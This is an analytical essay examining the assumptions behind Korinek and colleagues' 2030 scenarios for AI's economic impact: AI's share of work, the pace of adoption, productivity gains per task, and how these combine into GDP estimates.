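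Observed exposure can also overstate how much work AI can affect. Once a task passes the 100-use threshold, all the working time people spend on it counts, even if Claude helps with only a small part. Mouchel and colleagues built an index of what AI can do and found that about 12 percent of the tasks with observed Claude use fell in its lowest class, no meaningful exposure. Most of those tasks involve some drafting or documentation, but other work takes up most of the time. This overstatement is probably smaller than the understatement from omitting feasible tasks. In computer and mathematical occupations, for example, the feasibility score is 94 percent and observed exposure is 33 percent.

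### Is 20 percent in 2030 still credible?

The new index also gives a more recent estimate of feasibility. Mouchel and colleagues had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs. The ratings were for a hypothetical 2026 AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. The average score was between 0.26 and 0.47, depending on whether the models were given background evidence about each task and whether the team adjusted the scores toward actual Claude use.

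All of these averages are above the modest scenario's 0.20 for 2030. They include half credit for tasks that need further software or image understanding. In the version with background evidence and no adjustment, the average is 0.31, and without the half credit it would still be roughly 0.19 to 0.25. The raters were fairly small models and may have underrated what larger models can do. The averages count each task equally, and weighting by pay would probably raise them, because well-paid occupations score higher.

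A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model solves, while the affected mass is a share of everything people are paid to do. A model can therefore improve greatly on a benchmark without becoming useful in any new occupation, or become useful across many jobs while still failing most of the test.

The Remote Labor Index resembles paid work more closely than most benchmarks do. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index*, the October 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues that introduced it, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement reported a score of 41.3 percent for that model. The other models with scores in the same table got between 17.9 and 21.3 percent.

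The index is stricter than the affected mass in one respect, because an agent has to deliver the whole project at a professional standard, while a task belongs to the affected mass even if AI only helps with it. A freelancer might save hours by starting from an attempt that fails on the index. But freelance projects are also unusually easy to hand over, because they come with a description of the work and end in a product someone can judge. Much of an ordinary office job is finding out what needs doing, getting information from colleagues and answering for the result. So 41.3 percent is not an estimate of the share of cognitive work that AI can do.

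METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its original paper on the method, defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It was 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 by January 2026, when METR researcher David Rein discussed the method in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR concluded in a later report that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

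These figures are hard to convert into a share of the economy's work. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who treat the results as a forecast for knowledge workers in general. Task length is also rarely what keeps AI out of ordinary jobs. Most office tasks take less than 4 hours and 50 minutes, so if length were the only barrier, AI could already complete at least half of them. Refilling a prescription takes minutes, but it requires access to the pharmacy's records and someone who is legally responsible for the decision, and a longer time horizon provides neither. A 50 percent success rate may also be too low for work in which mistakes are expensive or hard to spot.

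The benchmarks show that AI capability is advancing quickly, though they can't be used to calculate the affected mass. In the modest scenario, the share of cognitive work that AI can affect rises from 22 to 32 percent in three and a half years, and the starting figure was probably too low. Given this and the newer feasibility ratings, 20 percent of all work is hard to defend as an estimate for 2030. AI can probably affect more than that already. The median respondent to the survey that accompanied the paper also expected more. They thought AI would handle six of eight listed tasks as well as a skilled professional by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues convert to an affected mass of 0.44. A quarter of respondents gave answers that imply 0.20 or less.

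The modest scenario's GDP result could still come true even with a larger affected mass, because the model only uses the affected mass multiplied by the diffusion share. An affected mass of 0.40 and a diffusion share of 0.10 give the same 4 percent of task instances as 0.20 and 0.20. But 0.10 is the diffusion share for mid-2026, so it would have to be no higher in 2030. People would still be using AI for only a tenth of what it could do, when it could affect almost two thirds of cognitive work.

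### The ceiling and the missing robots

The model's ceiling of 62.4 percent assumes that AI will eventually be able to affect all work in cognitive occupations and none in other occupations. Both parts of that assumption are too absolute. The cognitive group includes nurses, surgeons and kindergarten teachers, who do much of their work with their hands or face to face. General pediatricians score only 0.05 on Mouchel and colleagues' calibrated index, compared with 0.48 in the 2023 ratings. To affect 80 percent of cognitive work, as in the extreme scenario, AI would need to affect either some of this hands-on and face-to-face work or almost all of the other work in the group.

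The more serious objection is to the second half of the assumption, which leaves out robotics. This limits how much work AI can affect even in the extreme scenario, and Korinek and colleagues give the omission as their main reason for stopping at 2030.

The start of 2030 is a reasonable place to end the forecast. In the extreme scenario, AI is still a fifth short of the ceiling at that point. If the same curve continued, AI would reach about 95 percent of cognitive work by 2032, leaving the model almost no room for further gains in capability. Any longer forecast would depend heavily on what robots could do.

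Even before 2030, the omission is harder to justify in the extreme scenario than in the other two. AI that can affect four fifths of cognitive work can presumably help with much of robot engineering and programming. General-purpose models are already getting better at controlling robots, at least in simulation. In Anthropic's November table, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a simulated robotics test, while the other models with scores got between 27.6 and 39.4 percent. Companies would still have to manufacture the robots and install them in workplaces. If that remains slow, the cap is plausible through the start of 2030, even while AI transforms robot design.

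## Adoption: how much of that work is actually done with AI

If AI can review contracts and lawyers use it on one contract in ten, the diffusion share (d) for contract review is 10 percent, whether AI does those reviews alone or only helps. Korinek and colleagues average the shares over all affected tasks, giving more weight to tasks that account for more pay.

Most adoption surveys measure the share of firms that use AI, the share of workers who do, or how often those workers use it, rather than the diffusion share, d. These figures can be far from d. For example, an insurance broker might have 100 employees on equal pay, each of whom spends the week on ten tasks that AI could help with. Forty of them use AI every day, but only for two of their ten tasks, and only in half the instances of those two. AI then takes part in 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 4 percent, of the affected instances. If every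 firm were like this one, surveys would find that 100 percent of firms and 40 percent of workers used AI, and that all of those workers used it daily, but the diffusion share would be 4 percent.

### How the authors arrived at 10 percent

The model's diffusion share for mid-2026 is 10 percent. Korinek and colleagues based it on the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms every two weeks about their recent use of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by number of employees, the share is 32 percent, because large firms use AI more. In 23 percent of firms, workers used generative AI in their own tasks, sometimes even though the firm had not adopted it.

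Korinek and colleagues reason that these figures overstate d, since adopters use AI for few tasks and only some instances of each. They give no formula for deriving 10 percent from these figures, so the number is a judgment. If firms with 32 percent of all workers account for all AI use, a diffusion share of 10 percent means those firms use AI in almost a third of the instances where they could. That seems high, since Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of adopters used AI in three or fewer of the 15 business functions in the questionnaire. But the affected mass in mid-2026 consists mostly of tasks for which people already use Claude, and AI use should be unusually common within such a narrow set.

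The product of the two inputs, which puts AI in 1.4 percent of all task instances, is easier to check. One way is to compare it with the share of working time spent using AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About 45 percent of US workers use generative AI for their jobs. If they all used it for as long as the executives do, AI use would take up 1.7 percent of all US working time, assuming a 40-hour week. The share of task instances that involve AI is probably higher than the share of time spent using it, because AI does its part of a task quickly and can work while the user does something else.

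The other check uses the closest thing to a direct measurement of d. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), US workers looked at a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation, marked the ones they perform, and then marked which of those they regularly use generative AI for. Reading documents to gather technical information had the highest rate, with 61 percent of the workers who do that task regularly using AI for it. More than half of all tasks had rates below 20 percent. The midpoints of the ranges in the published distribution give an average of about 20 percent, so workers regularly use AI for roughly one in five of the tasks they perform.

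Bick and colleagues did not ask workers who regularly use AI for a task how often they use it when they do that task. For AI to take part in only 1.4 percent of all task instances, those workers would have to use it about one time in fourteen. If they used it one time in five, AI would already take part in 4 percent of instances, a level the modest scenario reaches only in 2030. The 1.4 percent is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

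### From 10 percent to 20, 40 or 60

The diffusion share reaches 20, 40 or 60 percent by the start of 2030, depending on the scenario. Multiplying the diffusion share by the affected mass gives AI's share of all task instances. Dividing that result by 0.624, cognitive occupations' share of all work, gives AI's share of cognitive work.

| Percent | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
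|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected mass | 14 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Diffusion share | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| AI's share of all task instances | 1.4 | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| AI's share of cognitive task instances | 2 | 6 | 19 | 48 |

In the modest scenario, AI can help with 20 percent of all work, and people use it for a fifth of that, or 4 percent of all work. Axios shortened the third row to say that AI is used for 4 or 12 percent of "tasks", and the paper does the same in places. Taken literally, that wording would mean AI had reached only 4 percent of the kinds of work people do in the modest scenario.

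Adoption grows more than capability in all three scenarios. In the substantial scenario, the diffusion share quadruples while the affected mass roughly doubles. Rapid adoption can also make up for limited capability. Multiplying the modest scenario's affected mass by the extreme scenario's diffusion share gives 12 percent of task instances, the same as in the substantial scenario.

The paper's range for 2030 closely matches public opinion. In its survey of US adults, the median respondent expected people to use AI regularly for 40 percent of the tasks it can do. A quarter expected 22 percent or less, and another quarter 61 percent or more. The question was about tasks, though, and someone who regularly uses AI for a task may still often do that task without AI, so the answers probably overstate the diffusion share respondents have in mind.

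### What the newest surveys can reveal about the diffusion share

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, based on the Census survey. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averaged readings up to early October and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 percent of those with one to four. A firm answers yes if it used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, so a firm that used it for one marketing email counts the same as one with a fully automated claims department. The survey is therefore more useful for tracking how fast AI is reaching new firms than for measuring how much work is done with it.

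Even that requires care, because the question has changed twice. It originally covered only AI used to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) recounts that the share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, then jumped to about 18 percent when the Census Bureau broadened the question to any business function. Since October 19, 2026, the question has asked about "Super Intelligence", the term a presidential order requires federal agencies to use for AI. Readings from before and after that date may not be comparable either.

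Other surveys of firms give much higher figures. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of firms use AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly uses AI in at least one function. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36 percent of those respondents work at organizations with more than a billion dollars in revenue, so the survey does not represent the typical firm. McKinsey's figure also has little room to rise, so it might barely change even if the diffusion share rose from 10 to 60 percent.

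Surveys of workers come a little closer to measuring d, the diffusion share. About 55 percent of US workers say they use AI on the job, according to Census Bureau data reported by CBS News. But someone who opens a chatbot a few times a year adds almost nothing to the diffusion share, so the number of daily users matters more. If one employee in six used AI every day, and all of them had cognitive jobs, they would make up just over a quarter of cognitive workers. To produce a diffusion share of 10 percent on their own, they would need to use AI in almost 40 percent of the instances where it could help them. Less frequent users would lower that requirement somewhat.

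None of these surveys can yet distinguish the scenarios by the level of AI use. At the start of 2027, the diffusion share is 11 percent in the modest scenario, 13 percent in the substantial one and 14 percent in the extreme one. The uncertainty about today's value is larger than the differences between these figures.

### Comparing speeds

Speed is easier to compare than level. On the diffusion share's logistic curve, the odds, meaning the share done with AI divided by the share done without it, grow at a constant rate κ:

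$$\frac{d_t}{1-d_t} = \frac{1}{9}\,e^{\kappa t}$$

Here t is the number of years since mid-2026, when 10 percent of the work was done with AI, or odds of 1 to 9. Adoption takes 4.39/κ years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

| What spreads | κ per year | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories, 1899 to about 1920 | 0.14 | about 30 |
| AI, modest scenario | 0.23 | 19 |
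| Workers using generative AI, November 2025 to May 2026 | 0.33 | about 13 |
| Businesses using AI, November 2025 to October 2026 | 0.50 | 9 |
| AI, substantial scenario | 0.51 | 9 |
| AI, extreme scenario | 0.74 | 6 |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa, 1930s | about 1 | about 4 |

The business figure uses Census readings from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Those readings rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in eleven months, with the question wording unchanged. The worker figure uses two readings from the survey behind Bick and colleagues' work. The share was about 41 percent in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), and 45 percent in May 2026.

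On this evidence, AI is reaching new firms at about the substantial scenario's pace, and new workers at a pace between those of the modest and substantial scenarios. Both figures cover short periods, and rounding alone could move the worker figure by a quarter in either direction. The diffusion share could grow faster than the number of firms or workers using AI, because existing users can use it more often. There is little sign of that in working time so far. Weekly hours of use among people who use AI at work have been flat since late 2024, though hours will become a worse guide to diffusion as agents do more work without anyone watching.

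### The case for slow diffusion

Korinek and colleagues chose 2030 values that they describe as below the recent pace of adoption, partly because earlier technologies spread much more slowly. The broadest of the three studies they cite, by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies arrived sooner. This average is of little use for predicting US adoption before 2030, because it measures how long a technology took to reach a country, and AI is already in use in the United States.

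Paul David's study of the electric motor is more relevant. In 1899, electric motors supplied under 5 percent of factories' mechanical power, and two decades later they supplied only slightly more than half. Much of the benefit came when factories gave each machine its own motor. They no longer had to arrange machines around a central drive shaft, so they could use single-story buildings laid out to suit the flow of work, but they had to build new plants to do so. Even the modest scenario has AI spreading faster than electric motors did.

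Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn is less clear evidence for slow diffusion. Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of each state's corn acreage planted with hybrid seed. Iowa's farmers went from 10 to 90 percent in about four years, faster than AI spreads in the extreme scenario. Alabama's farmers had barely begun to switch by the time Iowa's had finished. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies went first where they expected the most profit. Once suitable seed was available, farmers switched faster where it raised their profits more, and they didn't have to reorganize their farms to use it.

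### Is AI more like seed or like motors?

If AI can take over a task while the rest of the workplace stays the same, it could spread as quickly as hybrid corn did in Iowa. Chatbots needed no new wiring or machinery, since workers already had computers and internet access. Nearly half of US workers were using generative AI within three and a half years of ChatGPT's release. In earlier work, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* reaches a similar conclusion from payment records and attributes the spread to falling costs. Agents could extend this pattern to longer tasks, because an agent that can operate a firm's existing software and read its email can, in principle, do a task without the firm redesigning its processes first.

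People may also use AI for more of their work as they gain experience. Bick and colleagues found that people who have used AI longer use it for more of their tasks, and that workers with one task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, after which each further use takes little. If so, part of the gap between the share of workers who use AI and the diffusion share will close without any new technology.

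Peter McCrory, one of the scenario paper's authors, sees more resemblance to the electric motor, though he expects AI to spread much faster. In a September 2026 conversation with the economist Jason Furman at Harvard, he argued that a capable model also needs context (reported in Chinese in 赵 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*). A large firm keeps its information in separate systems behind internal barriers, and a model that cannot reach it may make little difference. The firm first has to reorganize its data and supply the background that an experienced employee would already have. McCrory said companies are now in an expensive period of experimentation, the low part of what economists call a J-curve, in which a new technology's costs come before its benefits.

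Agents don't remove this obstacle. An agent that handles insurance claims needs access to customer records, permission to act on them and some way of learning the firm's unwritten rules. Current use also suggests that capability is often not the barrier. Bick and colleagues found that clerical and administrative workers use AI much less than would be expected from predictions of what it can do. They point to privacy and compliance rules, and to limited technical skills. Among receptionists and information clerks, 7.6 percent use generative AI at work, compared with 81 percent of computer programmers.

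Anthropic's Jack Clark also told NPR, in a story about the scenarios, that he expects the technology to keep improving very fast but enter the economy more slowly. The extreme scenario, however, requires people to adopt AI for tasks almost as soon as it can do them. Even if people used AI in every instance of the tasks it could affect in mid-2026, reaching 30 percent of all instances by 2030 would require using it in 44 percent of the instances of tasks it became able to affect later. This calculation assumes that AI could affect 14 percent of all work in mid-2026. If the true figure is 28 percent, the requirement falls to 9 percent, but the calculation still assumes that people use AI for all of that work.

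## Productivity: how much AI saves on each task

The gain per task (a) is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a task's old cost to its cost with AI, averaged over the task instances that AI takes part in. If a contract review takes $100 of a lawyer's time and costs $74 with AI, the gain is 0.30. A gain of that size means either that a lawyer with AI's help completes 35 percent more reviews in an hour, or that an AI system working alone does each review for 26 percent less than the lawyer would have cost.

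| Gain per task | Where the paper uses it | More output per unit of cost | Cost saved | An hour's work takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Modest, mid-2026 and 2030 | 35% | 26% | 44 minutes |
| 0.35 | Substantial, mid-2026 | 42% | 30% | 42 minutes |
| 0.45 | Extreme, mid-2026; substantial, 2030 | 57% | 36% | 38 minutes |
| 0.80 | Extreme, 2030 | 123% | 55% | 27 minutes |

The last column assumes that a person's time is the only cost.

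Korinek and colleagues call these "all-in" gains, meaning that they account for the time people spend checking and correcting AI's work. Suppose a market report takes an hour to write. With AI, an analyst spends 10 minutes asking for a draft and reading it, then 34 minutes checking the figures and rewriting weak passages. The gain is ln(60/44), or 0.31. If the checking and rewriting were ignored, it would appear to be ln(60/10), or 1.79. A faster model would hardly help this analyst, but a more accurate one that cut the checking and rewriting to 22 minutes would double the gain.

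The values look low for work that AI does alone, since the computing for a contract review may cost only a few dollars. They make sense if most of the cost comes from connecting the system to the firm's files, supervising it and dealing with its mistakes. If those costs also fell, and AI did a 100-dollar review for 5 dollars in total, the gain would be 3.0, far above any value in the scenarios.

The gain in the extreme scenario starts where the gain in the substantial one ends, while in the modest scenario it never rises above 0.30. AI could still improve in the modest scenario, because the gain is an average over a changing mix of work. AI's share of task instances almost triples in that scenario, from 1.4 to 4 percent. If the gain on the original 1.4 percent rose to 0.40 but the gain on the newly added work were only 0.25, the average would still be about 0.30. People probably start with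 the work that AI helps with most, so the added work is likely to lower the average somewhat.

### Evidence from workplaces

Korinek and colleagues draw their starting values from field trials and from firms at the frontier of AI use. The best-known study they cite is *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Agents who had the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced resolved roughly a third more. These gains already account for any time agents spent reading and correcting the suggestions. The 15 percent gain equals 0.14 log points, less than half of the modest scenario's 0.30.

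Software developers gained more in randomized trials that the paper does not rely on. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave randomly chosen developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6 to 46 percent.

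Korinek and colleagues take their evidence on a frontier firm from Anthropic itself, where Saffron Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 132 engineers and researchers how Claude had changed their work. On average, respondents said that they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and that it made them 50 percent more productive. They estimated that the figures a year earlier were 28 and 20 percent. If the 50 percent refers to all of their work, the gain on the part done with Claude was larger, at about 0.6 log points. But these are the respondents' own estimates, and their employer sells Claude. Some reported spending much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code.

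The third study the paper cites, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), is far larger. It tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, including agents that work unsupervised, made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of code changes). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that users can install.

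The right figure for the gain per task depends on what counts as a task. If the task is writing code, the rise in commits, 1.03 log points, is the closer match. Releases rose less because people still have to review the code and decide what to ship. The scenario model already allows for such bottlenecks when it combines tasks, so using the gain from releases, 0.26, would count them twice and understate the gain per task. Commits, however, overstate it if AI leads developers to make many small changes of little value or to spend more hours coding. Demirer and colleagues could judge the quality of the software only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

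### The METR trials

METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced developers slower. Sixteen developers who worked on large open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly selected which ones they could use AI for. The tasks with AI allowed took 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, although the developers believed that AI had sped them up. They knew their code very well, which left AI less to contribute, and much of what they knew was not written down where a model could read it.

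In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results in February. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. The favorable end of the new recruits' interval, a 15 percent time saving, gives a gain of only 0.16.

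METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, the kind of task on which AI saves the most time. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

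In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) released in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the measure. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how far developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial.

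The table puts the workplace results on the same scale as the scenarios.

| Evidence | Change with AI | Log points |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-support agents, problems resolved per hour | +15% | 0.14 |
| Developers at three companies, tasks completed | +26% | 0.23 |
| Anthropic staff, self-reported productivity | +50% | 0.41 |
| GitHub developers, commits | +180% | 1.03 |
| GitHub developers, releases | +30% | 0.26 |
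| METR, early 2025, time per task | +19% | −0.17 |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers, time per task | −18% | 0.20 |
| METR, late 2025, new developers, time per task | −4% | 0.04 |

Demirer and colleagues cite a review that puts most published results between 15 and 50 percent, or 0.14 to 0.41 log points. Most of those studies tested chatbots and code completion, which are weaker than current agents. A starting value of 0.30 is therefore reasonable, and probably low for programmers who use agents. The value is much less certain for managers, teachers and sales staff, because no study in the table covers them.

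### Why Claude conversations suggest a much larger gain

Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory estimated a gain of 1.6 in a November 2025 study for Anthropic. The scenarios start from about a quarter of that figure, and even the extreme scenario reaches only half of it in 2030.

Tamkin and McCrory sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long the work in each would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken with AI. The average task would have taken about 84 minutes unaided, and Claude reduced that by 80 percent, to about 17 minutes. Completing a task in a fifth of the time is a productivity gain of ln(5), or about 1.6. Time savings ranged from 20 percent for checking diagnostic images to about 95 percent for compiling information from reports.

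The conversations do not show what happened afterward. A user may have spent another hour checking the answer or thrown it away. For extra time alone to reduce the gain to 0.30, people would have to spend 45 more minutes on the average task after leaving the chat. That much extra work is believable for a legal memo but not for a translated paragraph.

Claude's time estimates are another weak point. Tamkin and McCrory tested them on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own forecasts, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.50, but it tended to overestimate. If it overstated the unaided time by 50%, the true gain would be 1.2, still far above the scenarios' starting values. Adding 20 minutes of unseen checking would lower the gain to 0.42. Together, the two problems could account for most of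 the gap even if neither is implausibly large.

The choice of tasks matters too, because people bring Claude the work it does best. In a May note on measuring productivity, METR (2026) gives the example that Claude may make writing a memo from supplied source material five times as fast, but not speed up most other documents in the same official task category. Tamkin and McCrory apply the measured saving to the whole category. This extrapolation is less of a problem for the scenarios' starting values, since their gain per task covers only the instances that people do with AI. But it will matter more as AI spreads to instances that suit it less well than today's.

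Tamkin and McCrory also calculated what their estimate would mean for the whole economy. In METR's reconstruction of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11 percent of all pay. Multiplying 0.11 by 1.6 gives 0.18, an increase in labor productivity of about 18 log points. Over ten years, that adds 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would double the rate since 2019.

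The calculation assumes that within ten years everyone uses AI for every instance of those tasks, while AI gets no better than it was in November 2025. It also assumes no gain on tasks missing from the sample, and enough investment to keep up with the higher productivity. Tamkin and McCrory present the result as an exercise, not a prediction. With the substantial scenario's starting gain of 0.35 instead of 1.6, the same method gives 0.4 points a year. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity* reports that Anthropic later lowered its figure to about 1.0 points, to allow for tasks that Claude does not complete reliably.

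### Work that nobody needs faster

The gain per task measures how much AI reduces the labor a task takes, even if nobody needs the result any sooner. Suppose an analyst spends two hours a month on a sales summary that managers read at a meeting on the last Friday. If AI cuts the work to 20 minutes, the managers still read the summary at the same meeting, but the analyst has 100 minutes for something else.

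The analyst might use the 100 minutes to produce five more summaries that nobody reads. Records of AI use would then show ten hours saved across six summaries, although the company would be no better off than before. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick.

METR uses the example of a developer to show how far the measures can diverge. The developer divides the working day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. In ten hours, the developer produces five documents and one code change. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour. The old workload now takes six hours, so the developer is 67 percent faster at it. If the developer still divides the day equally, ten hours now produce five documents and five code changes. This new workload would have taken 30 hours without AI, so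 the speedup on it is 200 percent. The value of the developer's work rises by 124 percent if documents and code changes matter equally and each is worth more when there is enough of the other.

Since the model weights tasks by their 2024 pay, the gain per task should be measured on the work people did before AI. Studies of what people now do with AI will tend to overstate it. Anthropic's staff said that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Epoch AI, a research group, used AI models to estimate how long the work of contributors to OpenAI's Codex software would have taken without AI. On a small but growing share of days, contributors each produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours. That is a large speedup on the new workload, but the gain in value could be far smaller.

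App stores offer a test of whether people want the extra output. Demirer and colleagues examined four large software marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had grown in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

### Work that gets better instead of quicker

AI can also improve a task without shortening it. A lawyer might still spend an hour on each contract but catch more clauses that would later cause a dispute. According to Anthropic's explorer, AI can help people do a task "better or faster", but the model has only one number for both. That number can include the improvement if a better review counts as more output. If clients would pay 35 percent more for the better review, the gain is 0.30, the same as if the lawyer had done 35 percent more reviews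 of the old quality.

Studies that measure time would record no gain in this case. This affects both METR's trials and Tamkin and McCrory's estimate, which can also overstate the gain if the work gets worse. Some developers in METR's second trial said that their code quality, tests and documentation differed depending on whether they could use AI. In the customer-support study, the least experienced agents became both faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster and slightly worse.

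Better work may not appear in GDP either. If AI improves a contract review but competition keeps the price the same, statisticians will record higher output only if they adjust for quality. They can rarely do this for legal advice, teaching or management, so the measured gain in such work could stay near the modest scenario's 0.30 even if the true gain were much higher.

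## How the assumptions combine into the GDP figures

In the modest scenario, AI takes part in 4 percent of task instances and saves 0.30 log points on each. Multiplying the two gives 0.012, or an average saving of 1.2 percent across all the paid work people did before AI. GDP rises by more than this, 1.6 percent, and the same thing happens on a larger scale in the other two scenarios. The extra output comes from capital, because AI leads firms to use many more machines as well as raising productivity.

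### Hulten's theorem and the productivity gain

The first step uses a result the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one activity becomes slightly cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of total spending. If contract review accounts for 0.1 percent of all pay, it is 0.06 percent of all spending, because pay is 60 percent of national income. Suppose AI takes part in a fifth of the reviews and saves 0.30 log points on each. Productivity then rises by 0.0006 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.0036 percent. In a $33.5 trillion economy, that is worth about $1.2 billion a year.

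The calculation doesn't depend on what lawyers do with the time they save. In an efficient economy, people and machines already work where they add the most value, so moving a few of them elsewhere hardly changes total output, and only the direct saving counts. This reasoning holds for small changes and ignores monopolies, taxes and other distortions that keep people and machines out of their best uses.

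Adding up the savings over every task that AI affects gives the formula that Korinek and colleagues use for total factor productivity:

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx 0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

The symbol Δ ln stands for the gap from the no-AI path in log points. The automation share doesn't appear in the formula, so a review that costs 26 percent less adds the same amount to TFP whether a machine does it alone or a lawyer does it faster. The formula includes the 0.6 because AI in the model improves only work that people used to do. Work that machines already did before 2024 gets no better, and the paper acknowledges that this omission could matter for growth.

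| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of task instances (m × d) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Gain per task (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP gain by the formula, log points | 0.0072 | 0.0324 | 0.144 |
| The same in percent | 0.7 | 3.3 | 15.5 |
| Published TFP gain, percent | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Published GDP gain, percent | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |

The formula works well for the modest and substantial scenarios but overshoots by about two percentage points in the extreme one. Because tasks complement each other, spending on contract reviews falls as AI makes them cheaper, so each further saving applies to a smaller part of the economy.

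### Why GDP rises by more than twice as much

Suppose a lawyer's review costs $100 and an AI system can do it for $74. The lawyer moves to other work, also worth $100. The economy still has the review and gains $100 of new output. Of that $100, $26 is a productivity gain. The other $74 comes from the computers, software and buildings that now produce the review, and economists record it as a larger input of capital.

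If AI only helps the lawyer, the review takes the lawyer 26 percent less time. Output rises by the $26 of work the lawyer can do in the time saved, and no work moves to machines. So automation and assistance add the same amount to TFP, but automation adds more to GDP.

The larger gain depends on the computers and buildings being new. If firms had to take them from other uses, those uses would lose $74 of output and GDP would rise by only $26.

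If the number of workers stays the same, GDP rises by roughly the rise in TFP plus 0.4 (capital's share of income) times the rise in the capital stock. The published figures follow this pattern. In the modest scenario, TFP rises 0.7 percent and the capital stock 2.3 percent, so GDP rises by 0.7 + 0.4 × 2.3, or about 1.6 percent. In the substantial scenario, with 13.8 percent more capital, the formula gives 8.6 percent, close to the published 8.3. In the extreme scenario, with 56.3 percent more capital, it gives 35.9 percent, compared with the published 32.4. The last two estimates are too high partly because fewer people have jobs in those scenarios.

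### The output equation, worked for the modest scenario

Growth accounting takes the amount of capital as given. To find out how much capital firms will use, the model needs its price, which is the rental rate (r), the yearly cost of using capital as a share of its value. With the paper's fixed values filled in, the first-order equation for output per worker is

$$\Delta \ln Y \approx mda + (1-\rho)\,\psi md - 0.5\,\psi mda - \tfrac{1}{3}\,\Delta \ln r$$

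where ψ is the automation share and ρ the reinstatement ratio. The first term is the saving on all the work that AI takes part in. The second is the share of workers whom automation frees for other tasks, after subtracting those whom newly created tasks absorb. If the freed workers have as much equipment as everyone else, output rises in the same proportion.

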